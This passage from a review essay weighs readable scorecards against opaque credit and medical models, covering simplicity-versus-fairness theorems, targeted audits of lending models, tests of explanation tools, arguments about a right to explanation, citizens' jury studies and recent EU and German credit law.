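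Véliz and colleagues reply that the algorithm may already contain the value judgements. A system that recommends a course of chemotherapy may embody a view about how much pain a longer life is worth, and if the system is opaque, the doctor and patient can't easily find out. Durán and Jongsma would have the system list several treatments with their risks. If a patient gets only one option, they blame the lack of choice, not the opacity. A list helps, but somebody still had to decide how to rank the treatments.

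Tests can also miss a poorly chosen prediction target. A triage model that predicts death within a month could satisfy all four kinds of evidence and still put the patient with kidney stones at the back of the queue. Its developers can't tell from its success rate that death was the wrong target, because they calculated that rate by counting deaths. Reading the model may not help either, since every line of a scorecard can be clear even when the outcome it predicts is a poor measure of need. This is therefore an objection to relying on tests alone, but only a weak reason to prefer scorecards.

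Some harms also don't show up in the success rate. If a model overstates how serious a tumour is and a surgeon removes the tumour, nobody learns that the patient would have been fine without surgery. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials can reveal such overtreatment, and that none of the evidence Durán and Jongsma list can do so. They also note that an algorithm may be reliable at one time and place but not another.

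A success rate is almost impossible for the person judged to argue with. If a hospital tells a patient that its model is right nine times out of ten, she can't use that figure to show that she is the tenth case. If she can read the rule, she can object to a particular line. She still has some recourse against an opaque model. A lender whose model combines a hundred decision trees can correct a false late payment and run the model again. An applicant can therefore contest her data under either kind of model, but she can effectively contest the rule only if she can understand it. Muralidharan and Savulescu dispute that opening an algorithm's inner workings to scrutiny is the best way to secure contestability or fair procedure.

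### How simple rules can be unfair

A readable model can be less fair as well as less accurate, although many people hope it will at least be fairer. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) proves that, under certain conditions, an organisation that uses a simple rule to rank applicants and accept a fixed share of them gives up some efficiency and some equity. Efficiency is the average quality of the people accepted, and equity is the share of them who belong to a disadvantaged group.

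A simple model, in the sense used here, sorts applicants into cells. Each cell fixes the values of some inputs and leaves the others open, and everyone in it gets the cell's average score. A short decision tree does this, with each leaf as a cell, and so does any rule that drops some inputs and averages over them. At least one cell must contain applicants of different quality, or the model wouldn't simplify anything.

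The paper's example is a college that stops reading application essays. Disadvantaged students who write excellent essays lose a way to show their ability. If such essays are rarer in the disadvantaged group, the college also has a reason to mark down everyone in that group, because membership is now evidence of the quality of an essay it hasn't read.

A lending example shows the size of the effects. Suppose 500 people from an advantaged group A and 500 from a disadvantaged group D apply for 300 loans. An applicant's chance of repaying depends only on whether they have a clean payment record and whether they have savings.

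| Clean record | Savings | Chance of repaying | Applicants in A | Applicants in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 95% | 240 | 100 |
| Yes | No | 70% | 80 | 80 |
| No | Yes | 65% | 80 | 100 |
| No | No | 50% | 100 | 220 |

A simple rule that uses only the payment record puts 500 people in its top cell, and their average chance of repaying is 87%. The lender can't distinguish between them, so it picks 300 at random. The next table compares the expected results with those of three other rules.

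| Rule | Loans repaid, of 300 | Loans to group D |
|---|---|---|
| Payment record only | 261 | 108 |
| Same, but D applicants with a clean record and savings come first | 265 | 140 |
| Payment record and group membership | 266 | 0 |
| Payment record and savings | 285 | 88 |

Compared with the first rule, the second raises both the number of repaid loans and group D's share by accepting first 100 people from group D who are better than their cell's average. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's first theorem is that for every simple rule, there is a more complex rule that does at least as well on both efficiency and equity however many people the organisation accepts, and strictly better on both for at least one such number. The proof constructs the more complex rule by separating some people in D who are better than their cell's average, or some people in A who are worse, from the rest of their cell.

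The third rule illustrates the other theorem. Among applicants with clean records, 88.75% of those in A would repay, compared with about 84% of those in D, because fewer people in D have savings. A lender that sees only payment records can therefore make more money by also using group membership, and it then gives all 300 loans to group A. If it also looked at savings, it would have no incentive to use group membership, since savers with clean records repay 95% of the time in either group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that any rule that ignores group membership and merges people of different quality creates this incentive.

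The paper connects the theorem to a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records. Racial disparities in callbacks grew after the laws took effect, and one main interpretation is that employers relied more on race when they couldn't see the record. In an extreme case, group membership can be the best single input. Suppose that a good applicant needs at least two of three traits, and that each trait is present in 90% of group A and 10% of group D. If an employer hires half the applicants and can look at only one thing, 91% of its hires are good when it selects on a trait, and 97% are good when it hires everyone in group A. Yet group membership makes no difference once all three traits are known.

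The first theorem does not prove that the most accurate model is the fairest. In the example, the rule that uses both inputs produces 24 more repaid loans than the simple rule but gives group D 20 fewer loans. Kleinberg and Mullainathan find the same thing in an example of their own. The rule that improves both figures favours a saver from D over an identical saver from A, which the law may forbid a lender to do. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that admissions officers already take some forms of disadvantage into account, such as where an applicant lives or went to school. In the lending example, a lender that can't use the group at all realistically has to choose between more repaid loans and more loans to group D. The two rules also favour different people within group D. The 100 savers with clean records get 60 loans under the simple rule and 88 under the rule that uses both inputs, while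 the 80 people with clean records but no savings go from 48 loans to none.

The theorems assume that group membership makes no difference to quality once all the inputs are known. They also require the disadvantage to hold at every level, so that the ratio of A to D rises with each step up in quality, as it does in the example, from 0.45 to 0.8, 1 and 2.4. A lower average in group D isn't enough. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a case in which group D has the lower average overall but, after one input is dropped, the higher average in each cell, so the incentive is to favour D. Finally, each cell's score must be the true average of the people in it.

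Because of this last condition, they leave open whether the results extend to linear models, where the average for people with the same score may differ from that score. This question matters for scorecards, which are linear models over banded inputs. But a lender can set the risk for each points total to the true default rate of people with that total. The card then sorts people into cells with correct averages, and a more general version of the first theorem, which doesn't require cells to be defined by fixed inputs, appears to cover it.

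The theorem also covers many opaque models. An ensemble of a hundred trees that never receives the savings column will merge savers with non-savers, just as the simple rule does. The problem comes from discarding information that distinguishes people, and an additive model with forty inputs may discard less of it than an ensemble with ten. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's argument is therefore strong against very short rules but weaker against inspectable models in general. The theorems also don't establish how large the loss is. In the example, the best-of-both rule gains only four repaid loans in 300, though it moves 32 loans to group D.

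### The comparison with human judgement

Defenders of opaque models often point out that the people these models would replace or assist are opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that human decisions have serious transparency problems. They worry that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistic standard because those critics overestimate how well people can account for their decisions. London makes a similar point about doctors, whose judgement often rests on associations that nobody else can examine. A loan officer may sincerely say that she refused an applicant because of his debts when the real reason was his manner.

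In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the double standard argument to two premises and rejects it. The first premise is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a double standard, and specify two kinds of situation that call for more transparency from algorithms than from people.

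Both premises are open to doubt. A loan officer's reasons may be rationalisations, but a manager can question her about them, put a slightly different case to her and see whether her answers are consistent. An applicant she refuses can try another officer with different habits, while a model applies the same mistake to all 10,000 applicants. As for the second premise, it would be pointless to require a loan officer whose thinking is fully readable, because nobody can build one, but a lender can build a readable scorecard.

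Even if both premises were true, they would mainly help a deployer choose between an opaque model and a person, and a scorecard is more transparent than either. The comparison does show that opacity alone can't disqualify a model, since patients reasonably rely on experienced doctors who can't fully explain their judgement. But those patients can also ask for a second opinion, and a hospital that uses one model for everyone would have to provide an equivalent.

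## The case for allowing the complex model and auditing it

A lender can test its model properly and still end up with one that suits the lender better than the public. It loses money on defaults, so it has good reason to predict them well. But it may not mind if the model approves far fewer minority applicants, or if its borrowers default all at once in a recession. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) argue that an overseer should usually let the lender keep its complex model and run a targeted audit, which checks the model where the two sides' interests are likely to differ. They support this with a game-theoretic analysis and an experiment on American credit records, both last revised in May 2024.

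### What each side controls

The game is between a lender and an overseer, such as a financial regulator. The lender builds a function *f* that predicts an applicant's chance of repayment from their record *x*, and the overseer limits which functions the lender may use. She can't see how the function works, because it is too complex or is kept secret, so her rules can refer only to a short summary of it.

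The lender wants the smallest possible squared error, which is the average of (*y* − *f*(*x*))², where *y* is 1 if the borrower repays and 0 if not. The summary is a linear regression of the model's predictions on a few variables, *x*ₛ. It consists of the weights β that minimise the average of

(*f*(*x*) − β·*x*ₛ)²,

where β·*x*ₛ means multiplying each variable by its weight and adding up the results. Mathematicians call this a linear projection. It loses information, because many different functions have the same summary.

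The overseer moves first and announces the weights that the summary must show. The lender then picks the function it likes best among those that comply. Blattner and colleagues prove that it will choose

*f*(*x*) = βᴾ·*x*ₛ + *r*ᴬ(*x*).

The overseer sets the first term. The second is what remains of the lender's preferred model after subtracting that model's own summary. This remainder is uncorrelated with the summary variables, so the squared error splits into two parts, and the lender gains nothing by changing the remainder in response to the rule. The lender therefore keeps control of everything except the linear effect of a few variables, which the overseer controls.

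### An example with two inputs

In one of the paper's examples, the lender knows only whether an applicant has defaulted before and whether she has a home-equity line of credit (HELOC), which lets her borrow against her house. Half of applicants have defaulted before. In good times a HELOC is a sign that an applicant will repay, but in a recession it is a sign that she may default. The lender cares about the average over good and bad years, while the overseer cares about the recession.

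Four numbers describe any function of two yes-or-no inputs: an overall level, the effect of a past default, the effect of having a HELOC, and the interaction between the two. If the summary covers only past default, the overseer sets the first two numbers and the lender sets the other two. The paper gives the example only in symbols, so the numbers in the table below are invented. They assume that one in five applicants has a HELOC, both among those who have defaulted and among those who haven't. Each entry is a predicted chance of repayment.

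| Past default | HELOC | Lender's ideal | Overseer's ideal | Complex model, audit on past default | Complex model, audit on HELOC | Simple model, past default only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 90% | 83% | 80% | 83% | 81% |
| No | Yes | 95% | 73% | 85% | 73% | 81% |
| Yes | No | 70% | 63% | 60% | 63% | 62% |
| Yes | Yes | 80% | 58% | 70% | 58% | 62% |
| Average squared distance from overseer's ideal | | 136 | 0 | 36 | 0 | 10 |

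In the audit on past default, the overseer requires an average prediction of 81% for people without a default and 62% for people with one. The lender complies by taking 10 points off everybody. HELOC holders still score higher than other applicants, although the overseer considers them the worse risk. In the audit on HELOCs, the lender has to take 7 points off applicants without a HELOC and 22 off those with one. That produces exactly the function the overseer wanted, because she and the lender never disagreed about past defaults.

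The last column shows what happens if she bans complex models and allows only a rule based on past default. She can dictate that rule completely, but it ignores HELOCs. The rule is better for her than a complex model with the wrong audit and worse than one with the right audit.

### When a transparent model is the better choice

The same comparison works for any number of inputs. With a simple model, the overseer loses whatever part of her ideal function the model can't express. With an audited complex model, she loses whatever part of the conflict the summary fails to capture. Write *f*ᴬ for the lender's ideal function, *f*ᴾ for the overseer's, *x*ₛ for the variables in the summary and *x*ₜ for those in the simple model. The audited complex model is better for the overseer if and only if

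min over β of the average of (*f*ᴬ − *f*ᴾ − β·*x*ₛ)² < min over β of the average of (*f*ᴾ − β·*x*ₜ)².

In the example, the right-hand side is 10 for a simple model that uses past default. The left-hand side is 36 if the summary covers past default and 0 if it covers HELOCs. In words, requiring a fully transparent model is best only when the ideal prediction function is easier to describe simply than the conflict of interest is.

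The theorem also implies that the overseer should choose summary variables that describe the conflict well. General-purpose explanation tools instead pick the variables that account for most of the model's predictions. If she is worried about unequal scores between a majority and a minority group, the best variables are those that predict group membership. If she can observe membership itself, she only has to regulate each group's average score, and restricting the lender to simple models makes her worse off in almost every case.

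An apparent conflict between the needs of a model's developer and its user can disappear without an audit if the model is flexible enough. Suppose a company trains a screening model on its own sample of patients and sells it to a hospital whose patients are older. If patients with the same medical record have the same risk in both places, a sufficiently flexible model will suit both, because the best prediction for an 80-year-old doesn't depend on how many 80-year-olds there are. A simple model trades off accuracy between different kinds of patient, and training sets that trade-off to suit the company's sample. This assumes plenty of data, and that every kind of patient the hospital treats also appears in the company's sample.

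### The lending experiment

To test whether the condition holds in practice, Blattner and colleagues took about 300,000 credit files of Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained boosted trees on 80% of the files, using 518 variables to predict whether each borrower would default within two years. The imagined overseer wants accurate scores but dislikes a gap in average scores between minority borrowers and others. The researchers inferred minority status from names and addresses.

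The simple model was a linear regression on five variables, and each summary also had five. The general-purpose summary relied mostly on signs of past trouble, such as the share of accounts on which the borrower had ever fallen behind. The targeted summary included signs of access to credit, such as the average card limit. In the results below, the lender approves everyone with a predicted repayment chance of at least 85%, and each gap is the non-minority figure minus the minority figure.

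| Model | Gap in approval rates (points) | Gap in average scores (points) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no audit | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Boosted trees, general-purpose summary | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Boosted trees, targeted summary | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple model that the lender prefers | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Simple model that the overseer prefers | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

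In Blattner and colleagues' results, the approval gap fell *to* 1.0 percentage point with the overseer's preferred simple model and to 1.8 with the lender's, so both models removed most of it. Their introduction understates this by saying that a simple model reduces the gap "by only 1.0 percentage points". The targeted audit was still better on approvals and accuracy, but by less than the introduction suggests.

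The audit also reduced accuracy. The boosted trees started with a squared error 0.0169 below that of the lender's simple model, and the targeted audit used up more than half of that lead. The overseer's official concern is the gap in average scores, which was slightly smaller under her own simple model than under the audited trees. She prefers the trees only because they predict better. An earlier version of the experiment, which Blattner and colleagues presented in November 2021, shows the same choice more clearly. A neural network with a targeted audit had an AUROC of 0.828, against 0.795 for a 20-variable logistic regression that the overseer controlled. But the regression had roughly a quarter less disparity, measured in log odds, so an overseer who cared enough about disparity would have picked it.

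The more serious problem is that the simple model, a linear regression on five variables, is a weak baseline. In the same study, a logistic regression without the five-variable limit reached an AUROC of 0.863, while the boosted trees reached 0.867. A regression with hundreds of weights is hard to read, but a 30-line scorecard or an additive model might have come close to its performance. The researchers did repeat the experiment with ten and twenty variables, and the audited trees stayed ahead. Still, the right-hand side of their condition shrinks as the readable model improves. The experiment is good evidence against forcing lenders to use very short linear rules, but much weaker evidence against Rudin's default, which allows far better readable models.

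In a second experiment, the overseer cares only about how well the scores would predict repayment in a recession. The researchers added 50,000 people whose card applications had been rejected, and assumed that all of them would default in a recession and repay otherwise. Without an audit, the boosted trees had a recession error of 0.178, slightly worse than the 0.175 of the overseer's preferred simple model. A targeted audit cut the trees' error to 0.156. A general-purpose summary did almost as well, because the variables that predict default in normal times also identified most of the people at risk in a recession.

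Blattner and colleagues describe the audited trees as better for both sides than any simple model, but their figures from this experiment don't quite support that. The lender weights the recession at 20% and good times at 80%, which makes its average error 0.131 with the targeted audit, 0.142 with the overseer's simple model and 0.123 with the simple model it would choose for itself. The lender therefore gains from the audit only if the alternative is the overseer's simple model.

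### What the audit takes for granted

A targeted audit works only if the overseer knows what to target. The theory assumes that she knows the true relationship between applicants' records and repayment, and how her preferences differ from the lender's. In the experiment, the weights she imposed came from her own ideal model, which the researchers built by training boosted trees on the same credit files. A national regulator with access to credit-bureau data might be able to build such a model, but a patients' group or a small hospital buying software probably couldn't.

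Many faults also have nothing to do with a conflict of interest. Nobody stood to gain from the asthma pattern in the pneumonia project, for example. An audit for racial disparities could have missed it, while a doctor reading the additive model's graphs could find it by accident. The chance of finding such faults seems the strongest reason to want a readable model even when the overseer is competent and the conflict is well understood.

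The theory also assumes that the overseer gets a correct summary, but the summary may come from the lender or a company it pays. Blattner and colleagues cite research by Slack and others on ways to fool SHAP and a similar tool, LIME. A regression of the model's predictions on five variables is harder to fake if the overseer runs the model herself, on records that the lender can't distinguish from real applications. She would need permission to use the model but could do this without understanding it.

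An overseer could instead wait and fine lenders whose borrowers default too often. Blattner and colleagues think such penalties can supplement checks before use but not replace them. Results arrive late, and high losses in a recession may reflect a bad model or the recession itself. A lender that fears being fined for bad luck will turn away too many people.

The game leaves out the applicant. Both players care only about predictions and their consequences, so the theory gives no value to telling a refused borrower why she was refused. A fair average doesn't protect her individually either, because the lender might turn her down for some odd combination of six variables, which would sit in the remainder that the overseer never sees. Whether lenders owe her an explanation is a separate moral and legal question, but researchers can test whether existing tools could supply a useful one.

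### Tests of explanation tools on lending models

FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, ran such a test with Blattner and Spiess. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) examined tools from seven companies and several free ones by applying them to credit-card models. The models ranged in complexity from a logistic regression with 44 inputs to boosted trees and a neural network with 652. JPMorgan Chase and Mastercard's Center for Inclusive Growth were among the funders.

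No one knows the true explanation of a complex model's output, so the researchers couldn't mark the tools' explanations right or wrong. Instead, they used each tool to identify the main reasons for a rejection, then improved those inputs and recalculated the applicant's risk. If the reasons are real, the predicted risk should fall more than it does after similar changes to random inputs, or to inputs closely correlated with the identified ones. Some tools passed this test even on the most complex models, but others did no better than random choice. The weak tools also did poorly on the simple models, though the difference between good and bad tools was larger on the complex ones.

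Tools that passed mostly agreed with one another when the researchers grouped related inputs. One tool might point to payments 30 days late and another to payments 60 days late, which an applicant would consider the same reason. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) found that no tool was best at every task, and that even tools based on the same method, SHAP, varied in quality. An overseer who relies on such a tool therefore has to test the tool as well as the model.

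The results on discrimination support targeting disparities directly. Lenders have traditionally looked for the inputs that contribute most to a racial gap and then removed or altered them. When the researchers tried this with the inputs that the tools had identified, accuracy fell significantly and fairness barely improved. Automated methods, such as training the model to reduce prediction errors and group disparities at the same time, did much better. They gave the lender a range of models to choose from, some of them considerably fairer and only slightly less accurate. FinRegLab notes that the most powerful methods didn't necessarily depend on explaining the original model first. This counts against the view that an overseer must understand a model before she can make it fairer, though only for disparities that she has decided to measure.

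The tools were much less useful to rejected applicants. The researchers asked for a set of changes that would bring each applicant's predicted risk of default below 10%, the limit for approval. These are the averages across the tools:

| Model | Rejected applicants who would be approved after the changes | Changes per applicant | Rejected applicants for whom two tools suggested no change in common |
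|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 44 inputs | 80% | 8 | 62% |
| Small neural network, 44 inputs | 66% | 7 | 77% |
| Boosted trees, 652 inputs | 36% | 62 | 88% |
| Larger neural network, 652 inputs | 27% | 137 | 82% |

One tool found changes that would lead to approval for 98% of the applicants whom the boosted trees had rejected, but it needed an average of 235 changes per applicant. A quarter of the changes proposed for the boosted trees were also unrealistic, because they were larger than any the researchers had seen in the data over a year. The share was similar for the logistic regression.

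These figures probably make the tools look somewhat worse than they are. The researchers picked rejected applicants at random, including some with no realistic chance of approval, and in this part of the study they counted closely related inputs as different. Tools can also disagree without being wrong. They often disagreed about the logistic regression too, because an applicant can usually lower her risk score in several ways. With the regression, she or an adviser could check any suggestion by adding up the weights, but with the boosted trees she would have to ask the lender to run the model again.

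## The case that people are owed reasons, and what the law requires

A loan applicant may want to know why she was turned down even if the lender's prediction about her was correct. Some philosophers hold that people in her position are owed reasons, and that a deployer may have to accept somewhat less accurate decisions to provide them. Error rates alone can't settle whether these philosophers are right, because their claim is also about how an institution treats people.

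### What people need reasons for

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh discusses IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced to identify poorly performing teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and the teachers whom the city fired couldn't find anyone to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it couldn't explain.

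Vredenburgh argues that the teachers had lost the means of "informed self-advocacy". For that, people need to be able to influence the rules, plan their conduct to meet them, and get mistakes and unfairness corrected. These abilities matter most when an institution has power over people who can't realistically avoid it. They matter more for a credit decision than for a film recommendation, because an applicant may not be able to do without credit.

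An interest of this kind doesn't automatically create a right, because rights burden other people. Vredenburgh sets three conditions: the interest must be weighty, widespread and under threat; explanations must protect it better than the alternatives do; and the burden on others must be one that nobody could reasonably reject.

Vredenburgh argues that rejected job applicants need to know the rule the employer used and why the employer thinks it is a good one, even if they are given evidence of unfair treatment. Vredenburgh considers the case of Kyle Behm, who applied in 2012 and 2013 for low-skill service jobs for which he was qualified. Every employer used a personality test, and every one rejected him. A friend told Behm, who had bipolar disorder, that he had scored "red", the lowest result. That was enough for his father, a retired lawyer, to file a discrimination complaint. But most people,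 Vredenburgh argues, don't have a father who is a lawyer and wouldn't know from a colour that they had anything to complain about.

Vredenburgh therefore asks institutions for two kinds of explanation. One states the rule and the main reasons for it, so that people can object to either. The other describes what generally produces the outcome the rule rewards, such as what makes borrowers more likely to repay. This second kind would supply the causes missing from a scorecard, which London complained shows only associations. No predictive model contains this explanation, even one a person can read, so the lender would have to get it from social science.

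Others reach similar conclusions from different starting points. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, argues that using opaque algorithms for life-changing decisions threatens people's ability to shape their own lives. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, argue that a public agency respects the people it governs partly by giving them adequate reasons. If they are right, an agency that makes a correct decision but cannot explain it has still failed to give people something it owed them.

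### Objections to a general right

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation. They consider such a right superfluous, impossible to satisfy or a poor way of getting people what they need, depending on the version proposed. They also see no justification for demanding more of automated decisions than of comparable policies in other fields. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision about an individual, but they think these cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right.

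How often explanations help applicants is partly a factual question. An applicant can catch errors in her record without any account of the model, which supports Karlan and Kugelberg, but the same isn't true of a bad rule. If a lender penalises everyone who has changed address twice, a single applicant who learns of the rule and objects may expose a fault that affects thousands. Counting only the decisions that explanations would reverse therefore understates the value of explanations.

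Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, object that a duty to explain decisions fully would make them systematically worse. An explanation is useful for self-advocacy only if it is true and someone can check it independently. They argue that these requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended settings, where the decision-maker has to discover what matters and can't set the criteria in advance. A manager choosing someone to lead a new project might be an example. If she may use only criteria that she can state and others can verify, she has to ignore some of what she has noticed. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy can't by itself support a general right to explanation. They think people are sometimes owed full explanations anyway, on grounds of legality, fairness or trust.

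This objection is serious where the loss of accuracy is large. In lending, though, the lender has already chosen the outcome it wants to predict and can measure how much accuracy it loses by using a readable rule. If the loss is close to zero, the objection has little force.

In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) questions whether more accurate models reliably produce better decisions. In most high-stakes settings a person makes the final decision, and people use models badly. Buijsman cites an experiment in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time. They were right 53.9% of the time with the advice and 55.5% without it, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. In another study, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those given an 85% accurate system did worse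 than those given a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

These results are a good reason not to assume that decisions made with a model are as accurate as the model itself. They are weaker evidence that explanations would help. Buijsman reports that the usual kinds, such as scores for the importance of each input, have produced little or no improvement in experiments, although explanations designed to make a particular task easier to check did reduce overreliance in a few studies. The argument also doesn't apply to a lender that refuses people automatically, because no person is there to misuse the score.

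### A true reason or a readable model

Someone can accept that people are owed reasons and still deny that the deployer needs an inspectable model. Vredenburgh herself doesn't ask for one in every case. She would let an institution decide with a complex algorithm and explain its decisions through simpler, high-level rules, with experts available free of charge to help people use those rules.

Her example of how knowing a general rule can help people challenge decisions is an Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments. The system assumed that a person's income for the year had come in evenly. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would seem to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including those when she was out of work and rightly claimed benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could challenge the resulting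 debts without learning anything more about their own case.

But the Australian rule was simple, so a short description could be accurate. A short description of a hundred decision trees may leave out whatever decided the case. Vredenburgh recognises this problem. When the stakes are high and an institution distributes harms or entitlements, she thinks the right to explanation rules out opaque procedures that give people no opportunity to understand how to comply. When it distributes benefits, she allows more abstract explanations if everyone competes on roughly equal terms. She treats credit as closer to an entitlement, at least in American law, and would ask for more personalised explanations in societies where people depend on it more.

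A lender can also give a true reason without simplifying its model. It can rerun the hundred trees without the late payment and tell the applicant that she would otherwise have got the loan. That statement is exact, but it doesn't give her a general rule.

What a rejected applicant needs depends on what she wants to dispute. *Beyond Explanation (2026)* describes an applicant whom a lender refuses because of "insufficient credit history and high debt-to-income ratio". She understands the decision but can't challenge it. To do that, she would have to check her data, test whether changing it would alter the result, and compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. A lender could let her do all three with an opaque model, but it would still be harder for her to object to the rule itself.

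Buijsman suggests another way to keep an opaque model. On his view, the final decision is what has to be explainable. An organisation may therefore use the model in a supporting role, so that a person can explain the decision without referring to the model, but it shouldn't have the model produce the decision and a person check it. For instance, a bank might use an opaque model to pick out which bank statements a loan officer should read, and have her decide based on what she finds in them. This works only if she makes the decision herself. If the model recommends refusal and she finds reasons for it afterwards, the applicant gets an explanation that has little to do with why the bank refused the loan.

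People's claim to reasons is therefore a strong argument for an inspectable model when a score largely decides the outcome and people who knew the rule could contest it or change their conduct. Lending often fits this description. Emergency triage fits less well because a patient can't do much with the rule while she waits, though she or her family may want it afterwards if something goes wrong.

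### What the public chooses

Members of the public draw a similar distinction when researchers ask them to choose. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. The organisers selected 18 people for each jury to resemble the population of England in age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and prior views on automation. The jurors spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing the question, and received £500 each.

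They considered four scenarios and voted in each for one of three imaginary systems. One gave a full explanation but was less accurate than a human expert. Another was as accurate as an expert and showed which factors mattered but not how. The third was more accurate than an expert and explained nothing. These were the votes of the 36 jurors:

| Scenario | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate | Jurors who thought it very or fairly important that the individual gets an explanation |
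|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Matching donor kidneys | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

In the medical scenarios, jurors thought about saving lives and not wasting kidneys. One compared getting a transplant to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came out. In recruitment, accuracy seemed less important because they doubted that there was a single best person for the job. They also wanted rejected candidates to learn how to improve. In criminal justice, they worried about biased data and about whether a machine should make such a judgement at all.

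The design may have exaggerated this contrast. The witnesses in the medical scenarios included a kidney patient waiting for a donor, whom an inaccurate match could harm. Those in the other two scenarios were recruitment staff and criminal justice experts who would use the systems, so jurors did not hear from a rejected job candidate. The organisers also chose the accuracy levels to offer a clear choice, not to reflect real systems. Even so, the juries are good evidence against assuming that patients want explanations as much as professionals do. In a survey that van der Veer and colleagues cite, 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, though nobody had asked them to give up accuracy for it.

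In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) put the question to far more people, but much more briefly, in seven studies with 2,475 participants. People in representative samples from the United States and Britain rated the importance of being able to understand an AI's decisions at about 3.7 out of 5 on average, across some twenty uses. They rated it higher when the stakes were high or the system was allocating something scarce. In a further study with 261 Americans, the average stayed above 3.7 whether the system was 60% or 90% accurate.

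People's answers changed when they had to trade explainability against accuracy. The researchers gave them a slider that ran from a "completely accurate" system that was "not at all explainable" to a completely explainable one that was "not at all accurate". In the largest study, with 1,344 Americans, the average answer was on the accuracy side of the middle. High stakes and scarcity, which had made people value explanations more, moved them slightly further towards accuracy.

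The preference for accuracy was modest. Going by the statistics that Nussberger and colleagues report, the average was about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, and the effects of stakes and scarcity were tiny. It is surprising that the preference wasn't stronger, given that one end of the slider was a system with no accuracy. The instructions also defined accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes, which the researchers think may have made it more attractive. We can't tell from the slider what people would choose if the readable model were nearly as good.

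Neither study covered bank loans, and it is somewhat unclear which result would apply to them. A refused borrower, like the rejected job candidate, can try again with a better record, so I expect jurors would treat the two alike. In any case, majority opinion can't decide what an institution owes her, since most jurors will never have a late payment wrongly recorded against them. But van der Veer and colleagues make a fair point in arguing against a single rule for every field. A law that required explanations however much accuracy is lost would give many patients a trade-off they say they don't want.

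### European law

None of the European laws below bans opaque models. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Where it permits such decisions, the person affected can demand human intervention, give their own view, and contest the decision. The phrase "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage, so for several years it was unclear whether Europeans had a right to an explanation.

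Two rulings by the EU Court of Justice have made the position clearer. In case C-634/21, decided on 7 December 2023, a bank had refused a woman a loan after the credit bureau SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Such scoring is therefore generally prohibited unless one of the GDPR's narrow exceptions applies, according to the law firm Heuking (2026). The prohibition depends on automation, not opacity, so it would apply equally to a bureau that published a five-line scorecard and one that used a secret ensemble of trees.

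In Case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet then declined to explain the assessment properly. The court held that the customer could require an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must disclose the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

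According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI (2026)*, this ruling means the European right "now has content". The right restricts secrecy more than complexity. A lender can keep its hundred-tree model if it can truthfully explain how the model treated the applicant, and it seems acceptable to do this by rerunning the model with altered data. A post hoc explanation that names the wrong factors would not describe the principles "actually applied", so a lender that relies on one takes a legal risk.

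Germany has since changed its rules through the *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), which implements the EU's new consumer credit directive and took effect on 20 November 2026, according to the Hamburg institute iff (2026). Lenders must now tell borrowers when they have used automated processing of personal data to personalise an offer. The directive goes further by letting consumers whose creditworthiness is assessed by automated means ask for human intervention, a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, and a review of the decision.

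The same act amends the Federal Data Protection Act. The government had planned to add a section 37a on scoring to the latter in response to the SCHUFA ruling. In February, the industry association Bitkom (2026) objected that the draft section banned all use of address and bank account data, and said this would hamper fraud prevention. Such a ban limits the data a score may be based on, whether the score comes from a scorecard or a neural network, so a deployer can comply without making its model any easier to understand.

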